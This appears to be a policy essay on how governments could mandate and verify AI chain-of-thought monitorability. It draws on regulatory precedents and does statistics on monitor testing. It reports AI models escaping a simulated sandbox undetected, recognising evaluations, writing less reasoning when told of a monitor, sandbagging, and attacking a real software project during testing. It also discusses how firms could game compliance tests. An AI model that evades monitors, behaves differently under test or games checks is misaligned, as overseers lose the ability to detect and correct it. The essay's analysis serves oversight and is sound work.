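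Cars have a simpler recorder, which saves a few seconds of information about a crash, such as speed and braking. Many carmakers were already fitting these devices when NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, issued *Event Data Recorders* (2006). The rule set uniform requirements for how accurate and durable the data must be and how investigators can retrieve them, but only for vehicles whose makers chose to fit a recorder. NHTSA estimated the cost at $10.9 million even if carmakers fitted recorders more widely, which was less than a dollar for each of the roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks Americans were buying a year. It kept the cost down by giving carmakers until 2010 to comply, so they could change the recorders when they redesigned the cars.

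A similar rule for AI would specify how developers format and store the CoTs their models already produce. It would probably be cheap and wouldn't stop anyone from using a new architecture. But it would apply only to developers whose models still wrote CoTs. Carmakers had little to gain from removing their recorders, whereas Larch can save money by moving its model's reasoning into activations, which would leave it less to record.

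Even a simple recorder can take a long time to improve. Congress ordered a review of the recording period in 2015, and NHTSA (2024) extended it from 5 seconds before a crash, with two readings a second, to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. That gives investigators about 200 readings of each quantity instead of about 10. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Delays Event Data Recorder Mandate Until 2031* reports that the regulator has since delayed the change, saving the industry an estimated $36 million to $90 million between 2027 and 2030.

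### Telephone networks built for wiretapping

American police used to tap a phone by clipping a wire to the suspect's line at the local exchange. In the early 1990s, digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones made this harder. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) therefore required phone companies to build networks that could pick out a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order.

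CALEA doesn't prescribe how companies should comply. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) explains that police agencies may not require a specific design, and that a company that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. The FCC, which regulates telecommunications, can set a different standard if someone shows that the industry's is deficient. CALEA is therefore closer to a performance standard than to a design rule.

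It took eight years to settle that test. The industry published a standard in 1997 that left out several capabilities the FBI wanted. The government challenged the standard the next year and asked for nine additions, and the FCC granted six. The industry sued, and the court sent four of the six back to the FCC, which confirmed all six in April 2002. One phone company said the disputed features made up only 5% of what the police required. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) calls this dispute the main reason for the delay.

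Congress had authorised $500 million to help companies convert equipment installed by the start of 1995. Companies generally had to cover the cost for newer equipment themselves. By 2006 the FBI had spent about $450 million, nearly all of it on software licences. It estimated that the software was running on only 10% to 20% of landline switches, but on about half of older wireless switches and 90% of newer ones.

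These numbers were partly guesswork. Companies did not have to report whether they complied, so the FBI assumed that those that had stopped asking for more time were ready. Figures that five landline companies gave the auditors imply that 54% of their switches complied, far above the FBI's national estimate. All of their newer switches complied, compared with 39% of the older ones.

Buying a licence also didn't activate the software. The law treated older equipment as compliant until the government agreed to pay for converting it, so some companies waited. Two agreed to accept about $2,500 per switch. Another asked for $170 million, which the FBI called completely unjustified. The auditors could not judge whether the licences had been worth the price. The government would have the same trouble judging a price if it offered to pay Larch to make an existing model readable, because Larch would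 know the real cost and have an incentive to exaggerate it.

Companies and the police also paid a lot. One wireless company told the auditors it had spent about $14 million, and another said about $40 million. One internet phone company paid $100,000 for its system, plus at least $14,000 a month. Fixed costs like these are hardest on small firms, as they were under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's internal-control rules. The police paid about $2,200 for a tap with the new features, compared with $250 for a traditional one. Of the 82 agencies that ran taps, 31 said the charges limited how many they could run.

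Where the system worked, the police could often start a tap within a day, whereas before they had sometimes waited weeks for data. But by 2004, 88% of authorised wiretaps were on portable devices, while the FBI was still negotiating over old landline switches. Companies had also launched push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service for mobile phones, before they had a way to intercept it. Push-to-talk accounted for 16 of the 23 failed taps that the FBI described to the auditors.

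CALEA also raised a security problem, because a system that lets the police listen can let other people listen too. *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) describes a case in Athens where someone planted rogue software on a switch with a similar wiretapping interface and listened to about 100 senior members of the Greek government for ten months. A former National Security Agency official told Landau that the agency had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested. When Landau asked FCC staff in 2011 about testing the switches against attack, they said they had never thought about it.

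In 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China, had broken into major American phone companies. Gallagher (2026) reports at least nine in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers copied some information subject to court-ordered police requests.

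It is much less clear that CALEA let them in. Landau considered this almost certain in November 2024 but acknowledged that the press report about the breach didn't explicitly make the connection. At a hearing a year later, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell said the hackers had exploited the wiretapping system and called it an open door. An FBI official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the hackers did reach the wiretapping systems but hadn't necessarily entered through them, and that at two companies they had explored other parts of the network first. The FCC blames publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The evidence therefore shows that CALEA created a valuable target, but not that the hackers would have stayed out of the networks without it.

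The breach did not produce a lasting legal duty to secure the networks either. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA required companies to protect their networks against unlawful interception, but it withdrew the ruling in November under new leadership. It called the ruling unlawful and ineffective and pointed to security improvements that companies had voluntarily agreed to make. Outsiders have also struggled to check those companies' security. In Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026), Senator Cantwell accuses the two companies of keeping assessments of their networks from Congress.

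Storing a model's CoTs and letting other people read them creates a security risk comparable to CALEA's. Reasoning in readable text does not by itself give outsiders access. An archive of Larch's raw CoTs could contain Larch's secrets and its customers'. A law that requires such an archive should specify from the start who must secure it and who tests the security, which regulators neglected to do with CALEA.

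### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant their specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on the act's rules says the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually used, so in effect the law requires a faithful explanation.

This is easy enough with a traditional scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The lender compares the applicant's points with an average and reports the biggest shortfalls. But even here the answer can depend on which average the lender chooses, as in this invented case:

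| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who barely passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 50 | 60 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls 30 points short on credit history and 20 on debt, so the main reason is a short credit history. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls 20 points short on credit history and 30 on debt, so the main reason is debt. The official commentary accepts both methods.

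Machine-learning models are harder to explain because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Suppose a short credit history or a high debt alone lowers an applicant's score by 10 points, but the two together lower it by 60. A common technique, the Shapley value, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. The short history lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, so its share is 30, and so is the debt's. This is a reasonable way to divide the 60 points, but it could mislead an applicant, who would gain 50 points, not 30, by fixing either problem alone.

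The law gives lenders a reason to keep simple scorecards, though lenders also like these because they are cheap and easy to test. It has also created demand for tools that explain a complicated model's decisions afterwards. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. Lenders can comply with either approach because the law covers the explanation and not the model. It is hard to tell how many lenders have given up a more accurate model because of the law.

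A similar rule for AI agents would probably lead to many explanations written after the fact. Larch could keep its loop and have a second program produce a plausible explanation of why the agent deleted a customer's files. A loan applicant can at least check whether the debt in the letter is real, but Larch's customer couldn't easily check the explanation without some record of what the model was doing at the time.

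### What carries over to AI models

These mandates worked best when they covered something that changed little from year to year, everyone reported it in the same form, and the equipment was cheap compared with the product. Car diagnostics and crash recorders met all three conditions. CALEA had a single aim, but the networks changed faster than the standards did, and converting old equipment was expensive.

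The cost of complying depends on what the rule covers. Storing CoTs in a common format should be cheap compared with building and running a frontier model. Giving up a loop would cost more, and giving up latent reasoning might eventually cost more still. CALEA's record suggests that a law should apply only to new models, because companies complied much more fully on equipment they bought after the law passed.

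A common format is achievable for records of what an agent read, wrote and did, but less so for its reasoning. Trouble codes work for cars because engineers know how parts such as the catalytic converter fail, and researchers don't yet have a comparable list of the ways language models fail.

A crash recorder is a separate part. The car drives the same without it, and a new engine doesn't make its data less accurate. A chain of thought, however, is part of how the model solves the problem, so almost any change to training or architecture can affect what the text reveals.

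Stability is the condition that AI models fail most clearly. The earlier rules took years to have their full effect:

| Rule | Decision | Full effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car diagnostics (OBD II) | 1990 | 1996 model year | About 6 |
| Standard for wiretapping capability | 1994 | 2002, before further extensions | 8 |
| Longer crash recordings | 2015 | 2031, as now planned | 16 |

By comparison, OpenAI's models became much better at reasoning silently in a single generation, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. If a legislature had begun drafting a detailed technical standard when Sol came out, the standard would have been based on an outdated model before the first hearing.

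### Whether a design rule would freeze a poor technique

Suppose there is a 30% chance each year (an invented figure) that another method, such as reading activations, overtakes CoT monitoring as the best way to oversee a model. The chance that CoT monitoring is still the best method is then 49% after two years, 12% after six and less than 1% after sixteen. A rule that took as long to revise as the one on crash recorders would almost certainly protect an outdated method.

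Leaving the design to companies doesn't fully prevent a law from becoming tied to old technology. CALEA left the design to companies, but its standards and subsidies still tied it to landlines, though no clause required this. The government spent most of the money on landlines while the police were turning to mobile phones. The 2006 audit recommended that the FBI reconsider spending the last $45 million that way, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) reports that the FBI spent only $4.6 million over the next two years.

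California handled change better, mostly by revising its diagnostic rules often. Its 1988 system was limited but didn't prevent the state from adopting a much better one later. This is some reason not to wait for a perfect technique before regulating AI models. CoT monitoring is flawed, but reading activations is not yet ready to replace it.

However, a mistaken ban on latent reasoning would do far more harm than a poor diagnostic system in cars. The ban would forbid a whole class of models, whereas a poor diagnostic system never stopped a carmaker from building a better engine. Shah and Dragan's exception, for developers that can show monitorability has not suffered, would reduce that harm, but how much depends on how accurately monitorability can be tested. An expiry date would avoid relying on the test, but the ban might then lapse just as latent reasoning became profitable enough to tempt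 every developer.

The risk of lock-in is therefore a much stronger objection to a broad ban than to a cap of two loops, which would have had no downside for developers in *SMELT*'s experiments. If larger models need more loops, the regulator could raise the cap, as long as the limit is set in a regulation it can amend, not in the statute.

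## How a regulator could verify compliance

A cap of two loops does little good if nobody outside Larch can count them. Larch might claim that its next model scores well on monitorability tests, that the model's architecture limits how much it can reason outside its CoT, and that nobody rewarded or punished the content of its CoT during training. Each claim needs different evidence. Outsiders can rerun the tests if they have the model, and an inspector can determine the architecture from the code that runs it. The training history is the hardest to check, because training is over by the time anyone asks and the finished model may show no sign of what was rewarded or punished.

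### How many trials are enough

Suppose the law says that a monitor may miss at most 1% of planted sabotage, and Larch's monitor catches every case in a trial run. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

A monitor that misses 1% of cases has a 37% chance of a perfect score in 100 trials. That chance drops below 5% at 299 trials, so a regulator needs about 300 trials without a miss to say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. If the monitor misses one case, the number needed for the 1% limit rises from 299 to 473.

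A test this strict can also fail good monitors. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. Larch would reasonably ask for a longer test that allows a few misses.

The trials also have to be independent, and test builders often make many versions of a few scenarios. If Larch's 300 trials are 30 variations on each of 10 scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth roughly

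300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19

independent trials. A perfect score would then rule out only miss rates above about 15%.

Chance can distort a score in less obvious ways. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a false alarm at OpenAI. In the company's hint tests, a model answers each question 30 times with a hint and 30 times without. OpenAI originally kept every question on which the hinted answer was more common with the hint. But a hint with no effect will still appear to have one about half the time, and the monitor then loses marks for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist. During one training run, a score for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to fall for this reason.

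OpenAI now uses 18 of the 30 runs of each kind (with and without the hint) to decide whether the hint had a real effect, and the other 12 to score the monitor. If the model gives the hinted answer in 2 of 18 runs without the hint and 5 of 18 with it, the difference is 17 percentage points. This is less than 1.96 standard errors, or 25 points, so OpenAI drops the question. It would keep the question if the count rose from 2 to 9. Under the new rule, so few questions remained in the later part of the training run that OpenAI would not have reported a score.

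A monitorability law would therefore have to specify the questions, the analysis, and what happens when too few questions remain. Larch and Alder could take the same test and be scored on different questions, because a hint that sways one model may not sway the other. Ranking developers is harder still when most of them score near the top or bottom of the scale, where small errors can change the order. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that several monitorability tests put many models in those ranges.

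A developer asked for a model's "escape rate" could truthfully give different answers depending on whether it counts refusals. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents findings from pre-release tests, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report about them, gives the figures. In one test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of episodes, and counting those lowers the rate to about 16%. The 45% figure is the better guide to how well the monitor works, while the 16% figure is the better guide to how often the model and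 monitor together failed in the test.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that does well on planted sabotage can still be hard to use, because real sabotage is presumably much rarer. Suppose Larch's agents complete a million tasks a month and sabotage 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of the honest tasks would flag 90 sabotaged tasks and about 10,000 honest ones.

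| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest work | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, although this monitor would score 0.89 on OpenAI's g-mean². If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, Larch needs about ten full-time reviewers, who will mostly look at honest work and may well start clearing alarms too quickly. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest task in 11,000.

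A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first check raised about 90 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, a second that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones would leave about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones. But if both checks use similar models, they may make the same mistakes. A regulator should therefore ask what share of planted sabotage the monitor catches, how often it raises false alarms on ordinary work, and how many alarms staff investigate.

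### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. UK AISI's December 2026 results give reason to doubt this. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网 also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when testers told them about a monitor.

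A model that suspects a test might avoid misbehaving or reason more openly than usual, and either would make it look safer. In the worst case, only the trials that the model believes are real work are evidence of how it behaves in real work. If Larch's model suspected a test in 96% of 300 trials, 12 would be left. A perfect score on those 12 would rule out only miss rates above 22%. Larch would need nearly 7,500 trials to get 300 useful ones.

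The worst case is probably too pessimistic. A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which a model internally treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator needs that estimate to know how far to discount a good score.

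A regulator has less reason to discount bad test results than good ones. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of UK AISI's tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Under a law that followed this advice, Larch couldn't excuse a failed test by pointing out that its model had recognised it as a test.

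A regulator can partly avoid the problem of models suspecting a test by looking at real work. Redwood Research suggests collecting misbehaviour that a company has already found in its models' ordinary use, checking how fully the chain of thought set out the decision and plan to misbehave, and seeing whether a weaker but trusted model detects anything wrong. Nobody staged these cases, so the model had less reason to suspect a test. However, the sample contains only misbehaviour that somebody caught. Stress tests can partly make up for this, because they measure what the model can conceal and depend less on what it would choose to do.

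### Measuring an architecture

A model's architecture is the same whether or not anyone is watching. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduced opaque serial depth, the measure that Redwood's plan relies on. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without going through a readable step, such as a token of its chain of thought.

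The method measures a network's depth by breaking its computation into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and counting the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because the computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to the depth, so a wide network can do a lot of computation and still be shallow. By this method, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest has a depth of at most 11,662. The actual depths could be lower, because there may be a shorter way to do the same computation.

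Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers each layer produces for a token, *S* is how many tokens the model can take in, and the logarithms are rounded up. Suppose Larch's old model has 100 layers, with *d* = 8,192 and *S* = 131,072. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps and the whole model has a depth of 8,600. Here is how that compares with other designs built from the same layers:

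| Design | Layers between readable steps | Depth | Multiple of the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100 | 8,600 | 1 |
| 20 of the layers run 5 times | 180 | 15,480 | 1.8 |
| All the layers run twice | 200 | 17,200 | 2 |
| 20 of the layers run 50 times | 1,080 | 92,880 | 10.8 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 100,000 | 8,600,000 | 1,000 |

If the ordinary model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its depth is still 8,600, because each token is a readable step. The table also shows a problem with capping the number of loops. A cap of two would forbid the model that runs 20 layers five times but allow the one that runs all its layers twice, although the second is deeper. A cap on depth would avoid this. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written CoT and a depth above 17,000, so a cap at that level would let Larch keep a small loop but rule out substantial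 latent reasoning.

An inspector could estimate depth from a model's code in a few seconds with a program released by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Calculating it by hand can take hours. The program's estimates for the Gemma models were about 28% too high because it misses some shortcuts, but this matters little if the inspector also runs it on an open-weight model and reports only the ratio of the two estimates. The calculation doesn't need a trained model, so the inspector could do it before Larch spends anything on training.

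### What depth leaves out

A model's measured depth depends heavily on which steps count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* calculates that DiffusionGemma, which can make 48 passes over its text, is about 1.1 times as deep as a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts are readable, and roughly 48 times as deep if they aren't. A legislature would have to decide in advance which steps count or give someone the power to decide.

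Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if developers haven't added new symbols with no human meaning or retrained the model to use the text as a code for something else, such as its activations. The text still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training garbles the CoT. This definition makes it possible to calculate depth before training, but it also means that Larch's penalty on embarrassing wording wouldn't change the calculated depth.

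Depth also doesn't measure how much a model gets done in each step, so measuring it would probably have missed much of Astra's gain in silent reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra might still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, and that this could have contributed to its lower monitorability, but the cause is unclear.

Errors also occur in the other direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of long chains of very small calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw in their definition. A shallow model can also pick up skills from a deep one by training on its output, so they suggest that companies disclose such training.

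Most importantly, low depth guarantees only that long reasoning has to pass through the text, not that a monitor will understand it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures on tasks that a model could not do without writing out its reasoning. The failures involved harmless behaviour, so they may not carry over to sabotage, and the paper does not establish their cause. Still, a regulator would be unwise to accept low depth in place of a monitorability test.

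### Interviews in place of inspection

The employee interviews and channel for reporting false claims that Redwood Research suggests would protect trade secrets and have a good chance of exposing a simple lie. The people who design Larch's model, run it and pay for its computing would all notice if it looped 50 times instead of five. If 50 employees know the truth and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting a false figure, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

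If only five people know, the chance falls to 23%. Larch could keep the number small without meaning any harm, since companies already restrict who can see their most valuable designs. The decisions also aren't really independent, because colleagues have the same loyalties, own stock in the same company and share a fear of losing their jobs.

Interviews are even less effective at catching honest mistakes. An engineer may believe that a step counts as readable when it doesn't meet the regulator's definition, and colleagues can't report an error they haven't noticed. If an inspector ran the depth program on the code inside Larch's offices and took away only the ratio, this would reveal little more than an interview and give a much more reliable answer. The program handles only some kinds of code, so an evaluator might have to extend it. Interviews would then be most useful for establishing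 whether the code the inspector saw is the code Larch uses, which the program can't check.

Larch could show the inspector a model with two loops and serve customers one with eight. Technical methods for proving which model is running are not yet good enough to rule this out. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing models in use and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial production. But the technology is ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that wanted to cheat. A regulator could at least ask Larch to report the greatest depth it uses in practice, including on its internal agents, and make unannounced visits to compare the code with the report.

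### The history of a training run

Larch's third claim is that it never put pressure on the CoT, and whether a regulator can check this depends on how the claim is worded. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to chains of thought, which a regulator can't check without deciding what counts as strong. A regulator can more easily check whether any program that assigned rewards received the text of the CoT. Such a breach is usually a software mistake, in which a grader that should receive only the answer also receives the reasoning before it.

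Logs can expose such mistakes if Larch records what each grader received. An inspector would draw training episodes at random and look for reasoning text in the grader's input. By the same formula used for missed sabotage, checking 300 random episodes gives a 95% chance of finding a mistake that affected 1% of all episodes. This is stronger evidence than 300 behavioural tests because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and checking stored logs avoids that problem. A mistake that affected one episode in 100,000 would probably go undetected, although it would also have had less influence on the model.

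The sample can't reveal incidents that are missing from the collection it comes from. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

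Checking graders would be simpler than Anthropic's search for break-ins. But the company evidently didn't know at first where all the relevant records were, and it found the missing ones because an outsider had asked for transcripts. An inspector should therefore start with a complete list of training runs and compare it with an independent record, such as the computing time each team used. If the list accounts for only 90% of that time, the inspector can ask about the rest.

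A signed statement from Larch's executives adds little information, but it makes a false claim easier to punish and gives the executives a reason to check before they sign. Staff testimony can explain gaps in the logs, such as an early experiment whose records somebody deleted. It can also reveal intentions, as when an engineer remembers that the team chose a grader that penalised long answers in order to get rid of awkward reasoning, and the log records only the grader.

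OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed accidentally grading chains of thought, which suggests that developers can find such mistakes in their own records and are sometimes willing to admit them. A regulator can't learn from these cases how many mistakes went unnoticed or unreported. A law that punished every accidental breach severely would also discourage developers from looking, much as a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Lighter penalties for promptly reported breaches would help, as would heavy penalties for deleting logs.

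Even a perfect training record leaves some doubt, because training only a model's answers can also change its reasoning. The training history is therefore most useful for explaining a bad test score and for catching a practice early enough to stop it.

### Who does the checking

Under the White House Accord, the six companies are hiring their own outside auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to do the same. The law required them to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

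Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen half of 473 factories, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers later repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

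Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit. Factories audited under the new rules also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others, mainly because the worst polluters improved.

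The main changes were made together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. But it is unusually strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports, and that honest reports can change what firms do. The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. An engineer who returns to a chimney can measure the same pollutant with the same instrument, whereas two evaluators may disagree about Larch's model because they used different tests. A re-check would need stored copies of the model and the monitor, and the original test settings.

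AI evaluators have so far worried more about access than about who pays. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, points out that developers have let outsiders test models before release only on a voluntary basis. This testing often covers only the finished model, and Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with the same access as employees and publish their assessments of the developer's safety claims. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

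Embedded evaluation suits monitoring well. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists claims that an embedded evaluator could examine, including that monitors cover all of a company's internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating without permission, and are themselves trustworthy. Coverage is easy to overlook. If Larch's monitor catches 90% of sabotage in the work it covers, but covers only half of the agents' work, it catches 45% overall, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this. An evaluator with an employee's access could also run the depth program on the real code and sample training logs at random.

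This kind of work has some precedent. Wiblin reports that METR placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks, with instructions to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to launch an unauthorised AI system without getting caught. The tester could hardly have done that with access to only the finished model.

Embedded evaluators see much more than Gujarat's auditors did, but they have a similar conflict of interest when access is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back. People who work side by side for months may also become reluctant to embarrass each other. A regulator could adopt the Gujarat rules by charging developers a fee, paying evaluators from those fees, and assigning evaluators to developers.

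Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can do this work and their staff know one another. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, has moved from Redwood Research to METR, both of which investigated the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators also need weeks to learn a company's systems, so rotating them every few months would waste much of their time. A reasonable compromise might be to assign each evaluator for a year or two and have a different group repeat part of the work.

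The re-checks deter dishonesty only if the evaluator has enough to lose. Suppose a second group repeats one assessment in five and always recognises a false one. If an evaluator could gain $1 million in future business by giving Larch a falsely favourable assessment, it would need to expect a loss of more than $5 million if caught to be deterred. A small nonprofit may not have $5 million, but losing its licence to evaluate any developer could cost it that much.

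## How firms could comply on paper while monitorability falls

An honest, well-paid evaluator can still give Larch a good report on a model that has become harder to monitor. Evaluators report what their tests measure, so Larch has a reason to work on those results and neglect the rest. This is strategic compliance, meaning that a firm meets the letter of a rule, or the part somebody measures, while defeating its purpose. Much of it is legal, though some is fraud.

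### What the test leaves out

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why employers may pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. A worker with several tasks will shift effort to the one that earns the bonus. For example, teachers paid by exam results may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the exam doesn't measure.

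Suppose Larch has 40 engineers working on monitorability. Some work on the kinds of misbehaviour that the official test covers, and the others on everything else. Adding an engineer to either group is worth $1 million to Larch, minus $25,000 for each engineer already in it. Without a law, Larch puts 20 in each group. If a law makes each engineer in the first group worth an extra *R* dollars, Larch moves people until another engineer is worth the same in both:

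1,000,000 − 25,000*x* + *R* = 1,000,000 − 25,000(40 − *x*), which gives *x* = 20 + *R*/50,000

Here *x* is the number of people working on tested behaviour. If *R* is $500,000, 30 people work on tested behaviour and 10 on untested behaviour. If *R* is $1 million, nobody works on untested behaviour. Larch's score would rise even if the most dangerous misbehaviour were untested.

This happens because both jobs need the same people. Some work, such as keeping the chain of thought in plain language, helps with both, and Larch could also hire more engineers. But the example suggests that a regulator with a narrow test should be careful about how much depends on the score.

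### When cheating pays

If Larch cares only about money, it will break a rule when

*t* > *d* × *F*

where *t* is the monitorability tax it avoids, *d* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty. If the tax is $80 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must be at least $800 million to deter Larch. A single fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a violation, wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

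Storbeck, in *VW's dodgy diesel gains*, estimates that Volkswagen saved about €4.3 billion between 2009 and 2014 by skimping on emissions technology. The diesel fraud scandal had cost the company more than €32 billion by 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Volkswagen Reaches $54M ‘Dieselgate’ Settlement With Italian Owners* (2024). On these numbers, cheating made financial sense only if the chance of detection was below about 13%. PBS reports a smaller saving of about $50 a car, or just over $500 million, which would lower the threshold to below 2%. Volkswagen's managers presumably thought detection was very unlikely, or didn't expect it to cost so much.

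The U.S. Justice Department announced a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion, which together made up about an eighth of that cost. An AI developer might avoid much of the rest, because it would have no cars to repair or buy back.

The condition also explains why legal forms of strategic compliance are attractive. If Larch can raise its score without breaking any rule, *F* is zero, so even a small saving makes raising the score that way worthwhile.

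### Choosing easier cases

In December 1990, New York State began publishing death rates for each hospital that performed heart bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published similar report cards that November. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the database doesn't record. Surgeons could therefore lower their published death rates by turning away patients who were sicker than the data showed.

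Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found a way to detect this in *Is More Information Better?* Surgeons can choose their bypass patients more easily than hospitals can choose who arrives with a heart attack. The researchers compared both groups of patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, using records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They measured illness by how much hospital care each patient had needed in the previous year.

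By this measure, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those in other states, while heart attack patients did not. Mortality within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, which Dranove and colleagues attribute to the choice of healthier patients, because heart attack patients as a whole did no better. Among the sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

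Under the report cards, the published death rate improved while care for the sickest patients got worse. The report cards did do some good, because more of these patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. According to the study, which covers at most the first four years, the long-run effects could be positive.

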